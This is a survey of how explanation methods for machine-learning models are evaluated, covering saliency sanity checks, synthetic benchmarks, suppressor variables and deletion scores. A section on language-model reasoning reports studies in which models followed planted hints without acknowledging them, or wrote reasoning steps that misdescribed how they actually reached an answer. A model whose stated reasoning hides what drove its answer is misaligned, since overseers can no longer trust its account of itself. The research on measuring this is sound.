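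Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the test images. A digit on a black background is the only thing in the picture, so a good map of a trained network should highlight it, and a map of a random network might reasonably do so too. The two maps would then be similar even if the method worked. They built tasks in which the label depended on only one of two objects. In one task, they joined photographs in pairs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation marked both halves with an untrained network but only the espresso with the trained one.

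This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding by Sixt and colleagues, because training on the pairs may have changed the early layers, which the maps do respond to. But it does show that Guided Backpropagation isn't simply an edge detector. Yona and Greenfeld still accept that a useful explanation has to depend on the model, but they object that the check is too weak to choose between methods.

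Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised two further problems. First, a method does well on the check if its maps before and after randomisation are dissimilar, so a method that produced fresh random noise each time would get an excellent score. Second, gradients in these networks are rather noisy, which raises the scores of methods that use them.

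The other problem is that randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the plain surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot respond to it either, so the lake should be blank in a faithful map both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues also hid parts of images and compared the changes in the output with the maps' scores. By this measure, Guided Backpropagation was substantially better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, although it ranked below them on the randomisation check.

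The point about the lake is convincing for partly randomised networks, but less so where Adebayo and colleagues randomised every layer and Guided Backpropagation's maps still barely changed. Failing the full test is a good reason to distrust a method, at least until someone has tried it on images with more than one object. Passing is much weaker evidence in a method's favour, and researchers can easily read too much into it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces an image network called HiT, finds that HiT's maps change greatly after randomisation, and suggests that the highlighted regions are therefore what the model sees. The change is evidence that the maps are not mere outlines, but maps of noise would have changed as well.

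### Explanations of untrained networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* extends the concern from saliency maps to most other kinds of explanation. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested a great many places in the salmon's brain, without correcting for the number of tests, and found some that predicted the emotions in the photographs. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests will produce about 50 positive results even when there is no effect to find. Similarly, a researcher who inspects 20 saliency maps will often find four that look right for a figure.

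In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to language models with up to 6.9 billion weights, and to copies with random weights. Another language model described each feature the autoencoders found, then used the description to judge which words activated it. In many settings, the descriptions worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained models.

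However, the features from random copies mostly responded to one word or a few, while those from trained models became less tied to particular words in later layers. A single-word feature may correctly describe a random network, which does little more than pass its input along, so it would be a mistake to take a good score as evidence that the model had learned something. The scores separated trained from random networks better when the models were small. An earlier study of chess-playing models found much more meaningful features in trained models than in random ones.

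In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the explanation method rather than the trained language model. They fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values or held them close to their starting values. The resulting features scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. On a test of editing the model's behaviour, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for the fully trained one.

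The remedy in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is to compare each finding with what the same method finds in random networks. The researcher makes B random copies of the network, runs the whole analysis on each, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the real network) / (B + 1).

If 7 of 100 copies do as well as the real network, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, which most researchers would not count as a finding. Twenty copies are enough to get p below 0.05 if none of them does as well as the real network.

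The paper applies this test to probes. At every layer of BERT, a probe for the sentiment of film reviews did far better than guessing, but it could not be distinguished from probes of 100 randomized copies of the network. A random network still gives each word its own pattern, so a probe can learn that "awful" goes with bad reviews. For parts of speech, only probes of the middle layers could be distinguished from those of the random copies. In a third experiment, probes predicted the coordinates of places from their names, and those using the last layers of a trained model did much better than those using random copies.

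What the test shows depends on what the researcher randomises. In the experiment on places, the copies kept the trained model's representations of words, so it tested whether the later layers had added anything. The paper also calls the test a low bar, because several incompatible explanations can fit a trained network equally well. If a network computes its answer along two parallel paths and either is enough, an explanation that mentions only one path reproduces the output perfectly, whichever path it mentions.

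### The case for anecdotes

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses. Leavitt and Morcos also call intuition an indispensable first step. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers on chest X-rays because they had first seen a few maps that highlighted them. Odd-looking examples are often more useful for suggesting hypotheses than convincing ones, but authors who show only convincing examples leave the odd ones out.

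One clear counterexample can also refute a claim about all cases. Adebayo and colleagues illustrated their weight randomisation test with a single photograph of a junco, though the choice of bird hardly matters. If the saliency map for a network with random weights shows a recognisable outline of the bird, then such an outline does not prove that a network has learned to recognise birds. This example is clear because the researchers knew that the network had learned nothing. A strange map of a trained network would be weaker evidence, because the fault might lie in the network rather than in the explanation method. A single counterexample cannot refute the claim that the maps are usually right, which would require counting how many are wrong.

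Selecting examples better makes them more informative and takes little extra work. Heap and colleagues printed a random sample of features for each version of their largest model, along with the text that most activated each feature, so readers didn't have to rely on the authors' taste. Publishing the random seed lets others check the sample.

Showing the worst cases can be even more informative. An author could cover the region that each map marks, rank all the test images by how much the model's output falls, and print the four with the smallest fall. Readers would then see what failure looks like. Leavitt and Morcos recommend reporting where each example lies in the distribution of the measured quantity and including a baseline for comparison. For a saliency map, the baseline can be the output of an edge detector, shown in an extra column of the figure.

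## Toy tasks and other tests where the right explanation is known

Readers have to judge by eye what a good map would look like, even when a figure shows a method's worst maps beside an edge detector's output. Researchers who know the right explanation before they run the method can score its output against that explanation. They can get a ground-truth explanation by generating data from a rule they chose, by explaining a model simple enough to read, by setting a network's weights so that it runs a known algorithm, or by inserting a cue into a real input and confirming that it changed the model's output. Each approach relies on an assumption, and a good score is only as reliable as that assumption.

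### Generating data from a known rule

Suppose a researcher draws thousands of artificial flowers with random shapes, sizes and positions, and labels the red ones A and the blue ones B. Colour is the only clue to the label, so a network that labels new flowers correctly must be using colour, and a good explanation should identify it. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, mention a published test of this kind, in which Oramas and colleagues defined the classes by recolouring chosen parts of objects in artificial images.

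The researcher knows the rule behind the labels but only assumes that the network learned the same rule. A mistake in drawing the images can make that assumption false. For example, if the flowers are labelled by colour and the red is slightly lighter than the blue, the network could sort them by brightness and still get every one right. Recolouring a few test flowers without changing their brightness would show which rule the network uses. A saliency map would not, because it would mark the petals in either case.

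Accuracy is better evidence of what a network learned in toy data than in real data, since the designer can make sure that nothing but the intended cue predicts the label. But the network may use only part of the cue. In *XAI-TRIS* (2023), Clark, Wilming and Haufe trained networks to tell T-shaped from L-shaped blocks in noisy images. In the simplest version, each image has either a T near the top left or an L near the bottom right. A network could solve this by checking only the top left and treating an empty space there as a sign of an L. Clark and colleagues therefore counted both places as correct in every image, and one of their scores ignores omissions altogether. Write s_i for the importance a map gives to pixel i, and F for the set of correct pixels. The score is the share of the map's importance that falls on correct pixels:

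importance mass accuracy = Σ_{i in F} |s_i| / Σ_i |s_i|.

A map that marks one corner of the T and nothing else gets a perfect 1.

It is safer to measure what the trained network does. Hesse and colleagues did this with FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds that Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, describe and extend. The combination of beak, feet, wings and other parts determines a bird's class. To find out how much the network f relies on part j of a bird x, the researchers erase the part, fill in the background behind it, and record the change in the output:

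g_j = f(x) − f(x without part j).

The training images include birds with missing parts, so a wingless bird resembles images the network was trained on. This avoids the main problem with removing pieces of a satellite image. The test also works if the network hasn't learned the intended rule. If it ignores the wings and relies on the feet, the measurements will show that.

The remaining assumption is that removing parts one at a time reveals what each contributes. A network might recognise a bird from either its beak or its tail alone. Removing just one would then change nothing, so both parts would score zero.

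### Transparent models and hand-built networks

A researcher can also write the model by hand instead of training it. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe earlier work by Guidotti, who built classifiers from explicit rules and ran explanation methods on them as if they were opaque. What such a model computes is known exactly. But a set of rules has no gradients or channels, so this approach can only test methods that do not need them, such as LIME and SHAP.

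A neural network that runs a known algorithm removes that limit. Tracr, a tool from Google DeepMind, compiles short programs into the weights of a transformer, and anyone can set the weights of a very small network directly. The following one computes how far apart two numbers are:

f(x1, x2) = max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x2 − x1) = |x1 − x2|.

Each of the two terms is one internal unit with a known function. An explanation that described the first unit as a detector of large values of x1 would be wrong, because the unit responds only when x1 exceeds x2.

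Knowing the whole algorithm still does not settle which attribution scores are right. If x1 = 5 and x2 = 3, the output is 2. The gradient is 1 for x1 and −1 for x2. Setting x1 to zero raises the output to 3 and setting x2 to zero raises it to 5, so the formula used for the birds gives scores of −1 and −3. The Shapley value, with zero standing in for a missing input, is 2 for x1 and 0 for x2. The three methods disagree even about the sign of x1's score, and the Shapley value gives x2 no credit although the network uses it. All three calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The gradient measures the effect of a small change, removal measures the effect of losing an input, and the Shapley value divides the output between the inputs. A benchmark's designer must pick one of these as the answer key, and methods that compute something similar will then do well.

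Hand-built networks are also more neatly organized than trained ones. Training does not guarantee that each unit has a single function, so a method that explains a hand-built network correctly may fail on a trained one.

### When a useful feature has nothing to do with the label

The choice of answer key matters a lot when a model uses a feature that is unrelated to what it predicts. Let z be the quantity of interest and d a disturbance independent of it, both with an average of zero. The label and the two features are

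y = z, x1 = z + d, x2 = d.

On its own, x1 gives a noisy estimate of y, and x2 gives no information about y. Together they give y exactly, because x1 − x2 = (z + d) − d = z = y. The best model therefore gives x1 a weight of 1 and x2 a weight of −1, so x2 counts as much as x1 although it is unrelated to y. Statisticians call x2 a suppressor variable because the model uses it to remove the noise from x1.

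*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example. A physiological marker indicates a disease that is equally common in men and women, but the marker's normal level differs between the sexes. A model that knows the patient's sex can subtract the normal level and diagnose more accurately. A clinician who learns that sex influenced the diagnosis may wrongly conclude that the disease is linked to sex.

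Suppose z = 3 and d = 4, so that x1 = 7, x2 = 4 and the model's output is 3. The interventional Shapley value, which ignores the relationship between the features, gives 7 to x1 and −4 to x2. The observational version takes the relationship into account and comes closer to ignoring x2. If z and d are normally distributed with equal variance, the expected output is 3.5 given x1 alone and 0 given x2 alone. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can be added gives 3.25 to x1 and −0.25 to x2.

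In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked out how many popular methods behave on a similar problem with two features, and showed that most of them give the suppressor a non-zero score. Haufe and colleagues list LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, plain gradients and counterfactual explanations among the methods that do this.

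Whether the score for x2 is an error depends on what someone wants to know. An engineer who is considering removing the sensor that records x2 needs to know that the model relies on it, because without it every prediction will be off by d. The same score will mislead a scientist who wants to know what is associated with y. It will also mislead someone who tries to improve their own outcome by changing x2, because entering a different number for x2 changes the model's output but not y.

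Haufe and colleagues take the stricter position that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. They argue that this requirement applies to checking a model for faults as much as to discovery. Suppose a hiring model puts weight on the applicant's sex. An auditor who sees only the weight can't tell whether the model is using sex to predict performance at work or subtracting an irrelevant effect of sex from a test score, which would make its output less dependent on sex.

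This is a strong argument for telling the auditor about the data as well as the model, but a weaker one for giving x2 a score of zero. If x2 scored zero, the engineer would not learn that the sensor matters, and the auditor would not learn that the model takes sex into account. Haufe and colleagues accept that developers, physicians and regulators ask different questions, which no single explanation can answer.

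They also describe a method, Pattern, that passes their test. It replaces each weight of a linear model with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. In the example, the output is z, so x1 gets Cov(z + d, z) = Var(z) and x2 gets Cov(d, z) = 0.

### Scores on the benchmarks

Wilming, Budding and colleagues turned the suppressor example into images of 8 by 8 pixels. Two blobs on the left side, one above the other, depended on the class. The disturbance added blobs in both upper corners, so the upper-right blob carried no information about the class. They trained linear classifiers on 100 such datasets and measured how well each explanation method ranked the class-related pixels above the others. Even when the classifiers were nearly perfect, LIME and two methods that shuffle a feature's values and measure the increase in error reached an AUC of only about 0.6. SHAP did moderately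 well, and Pattern came close to 1.

These scores measure whether an explanation is right about the world rather than about the model's formula. The plain gradient of a linear classifier is exactly its list of weights, so it describes the formula perfectly. It still lost points because the classifier gives weight to the suppressor pixels.

Clark and colleagues extended the test to neural networks and compared 16 methods on their T and L images. No method was best throughout. Scores mostly fell when the background noise was smooth, which lets the network use background pixels to cancel noise in the block. When the blocks could appear anywhere and at any of four rotations on a smooth background, nearly all methods did worse than a Laplace filter, a simple edge detector. In that task, a convolutional network's explanations scored much better than a plain network's, although the two had similar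 accuracy (100% and 99.5%).

In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) adapted Pattern to networks. Their method, PatternLocal, fits a LIME-style formula around one input, then replaces its weights with covariances calculated from similar training examples. It clearly beat the other methods on T and L images when the class depended on a combination of the two blocks. It also did so when the blocks moved around, except on smooth backgrounds, where edge detectors did as well or better. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned the settings of PatternLocal, LIME and some of the others by comparing their maps with the right answers on separate images, in 200 trials per run. This is a fair way to compare methods, but nobody can do it for a real problem, so users will probably get worse results.

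Miró-Nicolau and colleagues published the newest of these benchmarks in September 2026. Its first dataset reduces the artificial birds to black-and-white silhouettes. The second turns each silhouette into a time series by tracing its outline and recording the distance from the centre, and the third is a table with three features. In all three, the answer key is the change in the trained model's output when something is removed or lowered. One of the benchmark's scores, similarity, scales the explanation e and the answer key g so that each sums to 1, then adds up their overlap, Σ_j min(e_j, g_j), so a perfect explanation scores 1.

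| Method | Bird silhouettes | Time series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| SHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.52 | not tested |
| Gradient | 0.38 | not tested | 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | not tested | 0.64 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | not tested | 0.64 |

RISE hides random parts of the input many times and scores parts as more important if the output was high when they were visible. DeepLIFT compares the network's activity on the input with its activity on a blank input.

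The gradient method scored 0.98 largely because of how the correct answers were computed. For the table, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues lowered one feature at a time by a single step of 0.01 and recorded the change in the output. For so small a step, the change is close to 0.01 times the gradient, so the gradient method was compared with nearly the same quantity it calculates. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT measure something different, the effect of each feature compared with a value of zero, and they may have measured it well.

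On the silhouettes, the ranking of the methods depended on the score used. The three gradient-based methods had the highest similarity, but their AUC was between 0.50 and 0.56, hardly better than a random map. LIME had the lowest similarity and the highest AUC, 0.93. It divides the image into patches that separate the bird from the background, so it identified the bird but not which part of it mattered. SHAP's score of 0.01 on time series may be partly due to its settings. It treated up to 1,251 neighbouring time steps as separate features, and the team used a small set of reference examples to keep the computation manageable.

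A narrower use of synthetic data is to check whether a method computes what it is supposed to. Calculating exact Shapley values requires the distribution of some features given any combination of the others, and real datasets are too small to estimate it from. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) provides datasets with known distributions, so researchers can calculate the exact values and measure the error in an estimate. This doesn't test whether the Shapley value is the quantity a user needs. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks Using Local Fidelity* (2026) uses the same benchmark to compare LIME and SHAP with random scores, a baseline that every benchmark should include.

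### Hints and the written reasoning of language models

Nobody can fully explain why a large language model gives a particular answer, but researchers can introduce one cause themselves. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint in the prompt, such as a statement that the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably changed its answer, and the researchers check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

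*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early results. Turpin and colleagues wrote prompts in which the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%, but their reasoning never mentioned it. In tests by Chen and colleagues with explicit hints, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

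Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. Claude's written reasoning calculated an intermediate value of 0.8 and used it to reach 4. The researchers also traced the model's internal computation and found that it had worked backward from 4 to get 0.8. This is better evidence than written reasoning that doesn't mention the hint, because it shows that the written steps misdescribed how the model reached its answer.

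Newer models acknowledge hints more often in some tests. *Lie to Me* (March 2026) covers over 10,000 cases with five kinds of hint. Claude Sonnet judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint, and an automatic pipeline scored it separately.

| Kind of hint | Cases | Acknowledged, judged by Claude Sonnet | Acknowledged, scored by pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
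| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Consistency and sycophancy hints put social pressure on the model, while using the grader and unethical hints means breaking a rule. Models acknowledged the second kind much more often, but rates varied widely between models. Step-3.5-Flash acknowledged only 13.9% of consistency hints, as classified by Sonnet.

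Weighted by the number of cases, the rates average about 70% by Sonnet's scoring and 83% by the pipeline's. Both are far above the figures from Chen and colleagues, but the models, the mix of hints and the scoring all differ, so the increase does not show that reasoning has become more faithful. For sycophancy hints, the two scoring methods gave 54% and 97%, probably because they use different criteria for acknowledging a hint. With a gap that large, a single percentage means little without the scoring rule. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that the rate also depends on where and how the prompt delivers the cue.

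Language models also usually pick their words partly at random, so some answers would have changed without a hint. Suppose 30% of answers switch to C when the hint is present, and 5% switch to C when researchers repeat the question without it. About one in six of the switches seen with the hint would then have nothing to do with it, so perfectly faithful reasoning would mention the hint as a cause in only about 83% of them. Asking each question several times with and without the hint would give a better estimate of how many switches it caused.

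The tests also depend on the assumption that faithful reasoning must mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava have cautioned that this can lead researchers to overstate unfaithfulness. A hint might, for example, lead a model to look again at option C and find a good argument for it. The reasoning would then give the real argument and leave out only what led the model to look for it. Barez and colleagues acknowledge this concern but consider any notable degree of unfaithfulness dangerous, because about a fifth of the recent papers they examined rely on written reasoning being faithful.

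Conversely, reasoning that mentions the hint may be wrong about everything else. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that hint experiments plant one known cue and measure one behaviour chosen in advance. Arcuschin and colleagues instead asked pairs of questions without a planted cue, such as whether X is greater than Y and whether Y is greater than X. Frontier models sometimes answered yes to both and gave reasoning for each, though at least one answer must be wrong. *Would this change your answer?* describes a way to find further cases by changing prompts and observing the answers. Some of the reasoning it found contained no false statement about causes, but readers could not have used it to predict what the model would do.

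### From toy tasks to realistic models

Researchers can't directly measure whether success on toy tasks carries over to real ones, because the right explanation for a real task isn't known. The nearest substitute is a real input with something artificial added. Gjølbye and colleagues used brain scans of healthy adults to which the dataset's designers had added three to five artificial lesions per image. The network had to tell compact lesions from irregular ones, so a correct explanation would identify the lesions.

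PatternLocal did best in most of the comparisons on T and L images, but it did badly on the images with lesions. One score measures how far a map's importance would have to move to cover the lesions, as a fraction of the largest distance between two pixels, so lower is better. PatternLocal scored 0.166 and Integrated Gradients scored 0.101. Both edge detectors also scored better than PatternLocal. Every method put at least 89% of its importance outside the lesions.

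The ranking changed when Gjølbye and colleagues counted only the regions that each map marked most strongly. PatternLocal then had the best distance, 0.102, against 0.166 for Integrated Gradients, although 83% of its remaining importance fell outside the lesions, compared with an average of 54% for Integrated Gradients. They consider this the more realistic comparison, and people do tend to look at the brightest regions of a map. But because PatternLocal led under only one scoring rule, its advantage on the toy images did not clearly carry over to the scans. Besides using more realistic images, the scan test used a different type of network from the main comparison on T and L images and scored patches instead of single pixels.

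A method that does well on one toy task does not always do well on another. PatternNet, a forerunner of PatternLocal designed to deal with suppressors, did well on Clark and colleagues' simplest task but worse than expected on most of the harder ones, especially when the blocks moved. The gradient method scored 0.98 on a table of three features but 0.38 on silhouettes. The ranking of the methods was somewhat more consistent. Of the five methods that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested on both the table and the silhouettes, LIME had the lowest similarity each time and SHAP the second lowest. By AUC, however, those two were the best on silhouettes, so the consistency of the ranking depends on which score is used.

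A method's failure on a toy task is more likely to carry over to real data than its success. A method that gives high scores to a suppressor among two features can do the same among thousands, and Haufe and colleagues value benchmarks as a source of such counterexamples. But Clark and colleagues warn that a benchmark could be too strict and lead people to reject a method that would have worked well for them. For example, faint blocks in heavy noise may be harder to explain than any data a particular user will encounter.

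A toy task is more useful the more closely it resembles the intended application. A team using SHAP to explain a flood model would learn less from T-shaped blocks than from artificial data in which rainfall, slope and soil moisture are related as they are in its own records. The team would still have to assume that the model trained on artificial data reaches its outputs in much the same way as the flood model.

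## Quantitative scores where the right explanation is not known

The team could avoid that assumption by testing SHAP on the flood model itself. Nobody knows the right explanation of its forecasts, so the team would have to compare SHAP's scores with something it can measure. It could delete the inputs that SHAP ranks highest and see how far the forecast falls, or change the rainfall slightly and see whether the scores barely change. It could also ask hydrologists which inputs ought to matter.

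*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) found 362 publications that introduce or use scores of this kind, and sorted the scores into 41 groups. The best-known scores belong to four families, each of which mainly measures a different one of the twelve properties that Nauta and colleagues list.

| Family of score | What it compares the explanation with | Main property |
|---|---|---|
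| Deletion and insertion | The model's outputs on altered inputs | Correctness |
| Agreement of a substitute model | The model's outputs on ordinary inputs | Output-completeness |
| Stability | The same method's explanation of a similar input | Continuity |
| Overlap with expert labels | What experts marked as important | Coherence |

Correctness and output-completeness are easy to confuse. Nauta and colleagues describe a correct explanation as "nothing but the truth" and a complete one as "the whole truth". A map that marks a single relevant pixel may be correct, but that pixel probably can't account for the output. Marking the entire image would account for the output, but the map would probably be wrong about most of the pixels.

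### Deleting inputs and watching the output

To draw a deletion curve, researchers rank the inputs by their scores in an explanation. They then delete the inputs one at a time, from highest-ranked to lowest, and run the model after each deletion. The deletion score is the area under the curve of the model's outputs. A low score is good, because the output falls quickly if the explanation ranks the most important inputs first.

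Take f = 3a + 2b + c, where a, b and c are all 1 and deleting an input sets it to 0. In the correct order (a, then b, then c) the outputs are 6, 3, 1 and 0. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of

(6 + 3)/2 + (3 + 1)/2 + (1 + 0)/2 = 7.

Reversing the order gives outputs of 6, 5, 3 and 0 and an area of 11. Averaging over all six possible orders gives outputs of 6, 4, 2 and 0 and an area of 9, which is the expected score for a random ranking. A score of 7 is good only because it is lower than 9, and Nauta and colleagues recommend always making the comparison with a random ranking.

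An insertion curve starts with every input deleted and restores the highest-ranked ones first, so a large area is good. Here the correct order scores 11 and random order again scores 9. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) reports insertion scores for several methods on a range of datasets. On average, SHAP and MAPLE, another method that fits simple models locally, did worse than random ranking.

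Some researchers subtract the deletion area from the insertion area, which gives 4 for the correct order and 0 on average for a random one. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) presents a method designed to optimise these two areas. Such a method will do well on their difference, so its result is weaker evidence of faithfulness than the same result from a method not tuned to the test.

Both areas depend only on the order of the inputs. An explanation that gave a, b and c scores of 100, 2 and 1 would also get 7. Infidelity, a score that Yeh and colleagues introduced, takes the sizes into account. Researchers lower the inputs by random amounts I, use the explanation's scores φ to predict the change in the output, and average the squared error:

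infidelity = average of (Σ_j φ_j I_j − [f(x) − f(x − I)])².

Scores of 3, 2 and 1 predict every change exactly, so their infidelity is 0.

### When either of two inputs is enough

The method works less well for f = max(a, b), again with both inputs at 1. Deleting either input alone does not change the output, as with the bird that a network could recognise from either its beak or its tail. The deletion curve is 1, 1, 0 whichever input is deleted first, with an area of 1.5, so every explanation gets the same score as a random one.

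Infidelity does distinguish between explanations of this model, but no explanation can reach an infidelity of 0. Suppose researchers delete a alone, b alone, or both, equally often. A perfect explanation would have to give a and b scores of 0 each, but those scores would also have to add up to 1. The lowest possible infidelity is 1/9, from scores of 1/3 each, while the Shapley values of 1/2 each have an infidelity of 1/6. No explanation is perfect because one number per input can't represent that either input is enough. Neural networks often have this kind of redundancy, since many patches of a photograph may each be enough to identify a dog.

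### What to put in place of a deleted input

The main objection to these scores is that the output may fall simply because the altered input is unlike the training data, a problem that also affected the removal test on satellite images.

The choice of filler also affects which explanation scores best. In f = 3a + 2b + c, suppose the filler is each input's average in the data, and the averages are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5. Deleting a now lowers the output by only 0.3, deleting b lowers it by 1.6, and deleting c lowers it by 0.5. The best order is b, c, a, so the explanation that scored best with zeros no longer does. Both results are correct, but using zeros measures the effect of having no a at all, while using averages measures the effect of having an ordinary amount of it.

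Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, ranked more than 15 explanation methods by deletion score for the same image network, using over 2,000 photographs. The ranking changed a great deal depending on the filler, such as zeros, average values, random noise or shuffled pixels. They also proved that the best method depends on the filler even for a linear model, where Integrated Gradients, RISE and Occlusion are among the best with zeros and plain gradients are best with added noise.

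Insertion rankings were much more stable across 11 fillers, but this doesn't show that they are reliable. An insertion curve starts with an image made only of filler, and Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the score builds up while the images are still very unlike the training data. They argue that insertion favours maps that quickly make the image more like the training data, whichever filler the researchers use.

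None of the existing fillers that Picard and colleagues tested both removed the information and kept the images realistic. Most were not neutral either, since the network confidently predicted classes for images made entirely of filler. Picard and colleagues improved the trade-off between removal and realism by generating a filler image for each network, designed to leave its second-to-last layer inactive. Other researchers use a generative model to paint in something plausible, but the outline of the painted area can itself reveal the class.

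Hooker and colleagues tried a different fix, called ROAR. They deleted the pixels rated most important from the images, then trained a new network on what remained. Because the new network was trained on images with gaps, a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information. According to the summary in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), many popular methods did no better than random on this test.

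Nauta and colleagues object that retraining no longer tests the explanation of the original model. Suppose two input features, a and b, have identical values in every training example, and the original model uses only a. After researchers delete a and retrain, the new model uses b and is just as accurate. This makes a look unimportant, although it was the only feature the original model used. Retraining measures what information the data contain, which may be what a scientist wants to know but is the wrong standard for someone checking a particular model.

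Deletion is most convincing when the altered input is one the model could plausibly meet. Setting rainfall to zero describes a dry day, and the artificial birds in FunnyBirds include birds without wings. There is no equally natural way to remove something from an ordinary photograph, so researchers should at least report whether their ranking holds when they use a different filler.

### Agreement of a substitute model

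Researchers often use "fidelity" to mean the share of cases in which a substitute model agrees with the original. Nauta and colleagues stress that this compares only the models' outputs and so does not measure correctness, even though the term sounds like "faithfulness".

High agreement can be easy to get. If a lender's model approves 95% of applicants, a substitute that approves everyone agrees with it 95% of the time and explains none of the rejections. Reporting agreement separately for approvals and rejections would expose this problem, but not a substitute that uses the wrong feature. In the earlier example of a loan model that uses only income, neighbourhood wealth tracks income exactly, so a substitute based on neighbourhood wealth alone could match the model's decision for every applicant in the data.

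Anders and colleagues proved a stronger version of this point. For any classifier, someone can build another that gives the same output for every example in the data but has any explanation maps they choose. Ordinary models can also differ in this way without tampering. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that SHAP can give different attributions to models that agree in their predictions, depending on the family of model. SHAP may be right about each model, since they may reach the same predictions in different ways.

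One reply is to also measure agreement on slightly altered inputs. Raising an applicant's income without changing the neighbourhood would distinguish the loan model from its substitute. But the data contain no such applicant, so this test has the same drawback as deletion. Another reply is that some users only need to know what the model will do. For someone forecasting how many applications a lender will approve next month, agreement on outputs is the right measure, provided next month's applicants resemble those in the test.

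### Stability under small changes

Stability scores measure how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. A common version takes the largest ratio of the two changes over inputs x′ close to x:

instability = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖,

where e(x) is the list of scores that the method gives for x. The score does not compare the explanation with the model, with the world or with what experts expect. It compares the method with itself.

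A correct explanation can be very unstable. For f = max(a, b), let b be 1 and a be 1.01. The gradient is 1 for a and 0 for b, because only a change in a would affect the output. If a falls to 0.99, the gradient is 0 for a and 1 for b. The output falls by only 0.01 but the explanation reverses, and it is correct both times. Shapley values, with zero as the filler, barely move, from 0.51 and 0.50 to 0.495 and 0.505. They are more stable here because they measure something that changes less, which doesn't make them more faithful.

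Nauta and colleagues cite a warning from Nie and colleagues that researchers should confirm that the output has stayed the same before comparing explanations. As the example shows, this check is necessary but not always enough. Stability is still useful for people who must act on explanations. If two nearly identical loan applicants receive quite different reasons for rejection, the lender needs to find out whether the model or the explanation method caused the difference.

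### Experts' answers as the key

Studies of images usually treat a box or outline drawn by an expert as the correct explanation. The pointing game measures the share of saliency maps whose highest point falls inside the box. Intersection over union considers the whole region that the map marks, and divides the area where the region and the box overlap by the total area they cover together.

An online catalogue of scores from the German research centre DFKI classifies these comparisons as tests of plausibility, because the labels reflect what people expect. The comparisons test faithfulness only if an accurate network uses the same evidence as the experts, and the networks that detected an enlarged heart from a hospital tag did not.

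*Quantitative evaluation of Saliency-Based Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) methods* (Cerekci, Alis and colleagues, 2024) used the pointing game to test saliency maps for a network that detects cancer in mammograms. Three radiologists drew boxes around cancers that pathology had confirmed, and a map's highest point counted as a hit if it fell inside a box or within a small margin. The network found 69% of the cancers in the test set. Grad-CAM scored 0.41, and the related methods Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM scored 0.30 and 0.35.

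When Cerekci and colleagues counted only the cancers the network had found, the scores were almost the same (0.41, 0.31 and 0.36), so the missed cancers had not lowered them much. They conclude that the maps often fail to show how the network reaches its decisions. That may be true, but the scores can't establish it, because the network might have been using tissue outside the boxes.

Two details of the study make the scores even harder to interpret. Eigen-CAM finds the dominant pattern in the network's last layers without using the cancer score, yet it did about as well as the methods that use it. The network also received two views of each breast as two channels of a single input. Grad-CAM normally produces one map for such an input, but a tumour usually appears at different positions in the two views, so the map's peak could fall inside the box in one view and outside it in the other.

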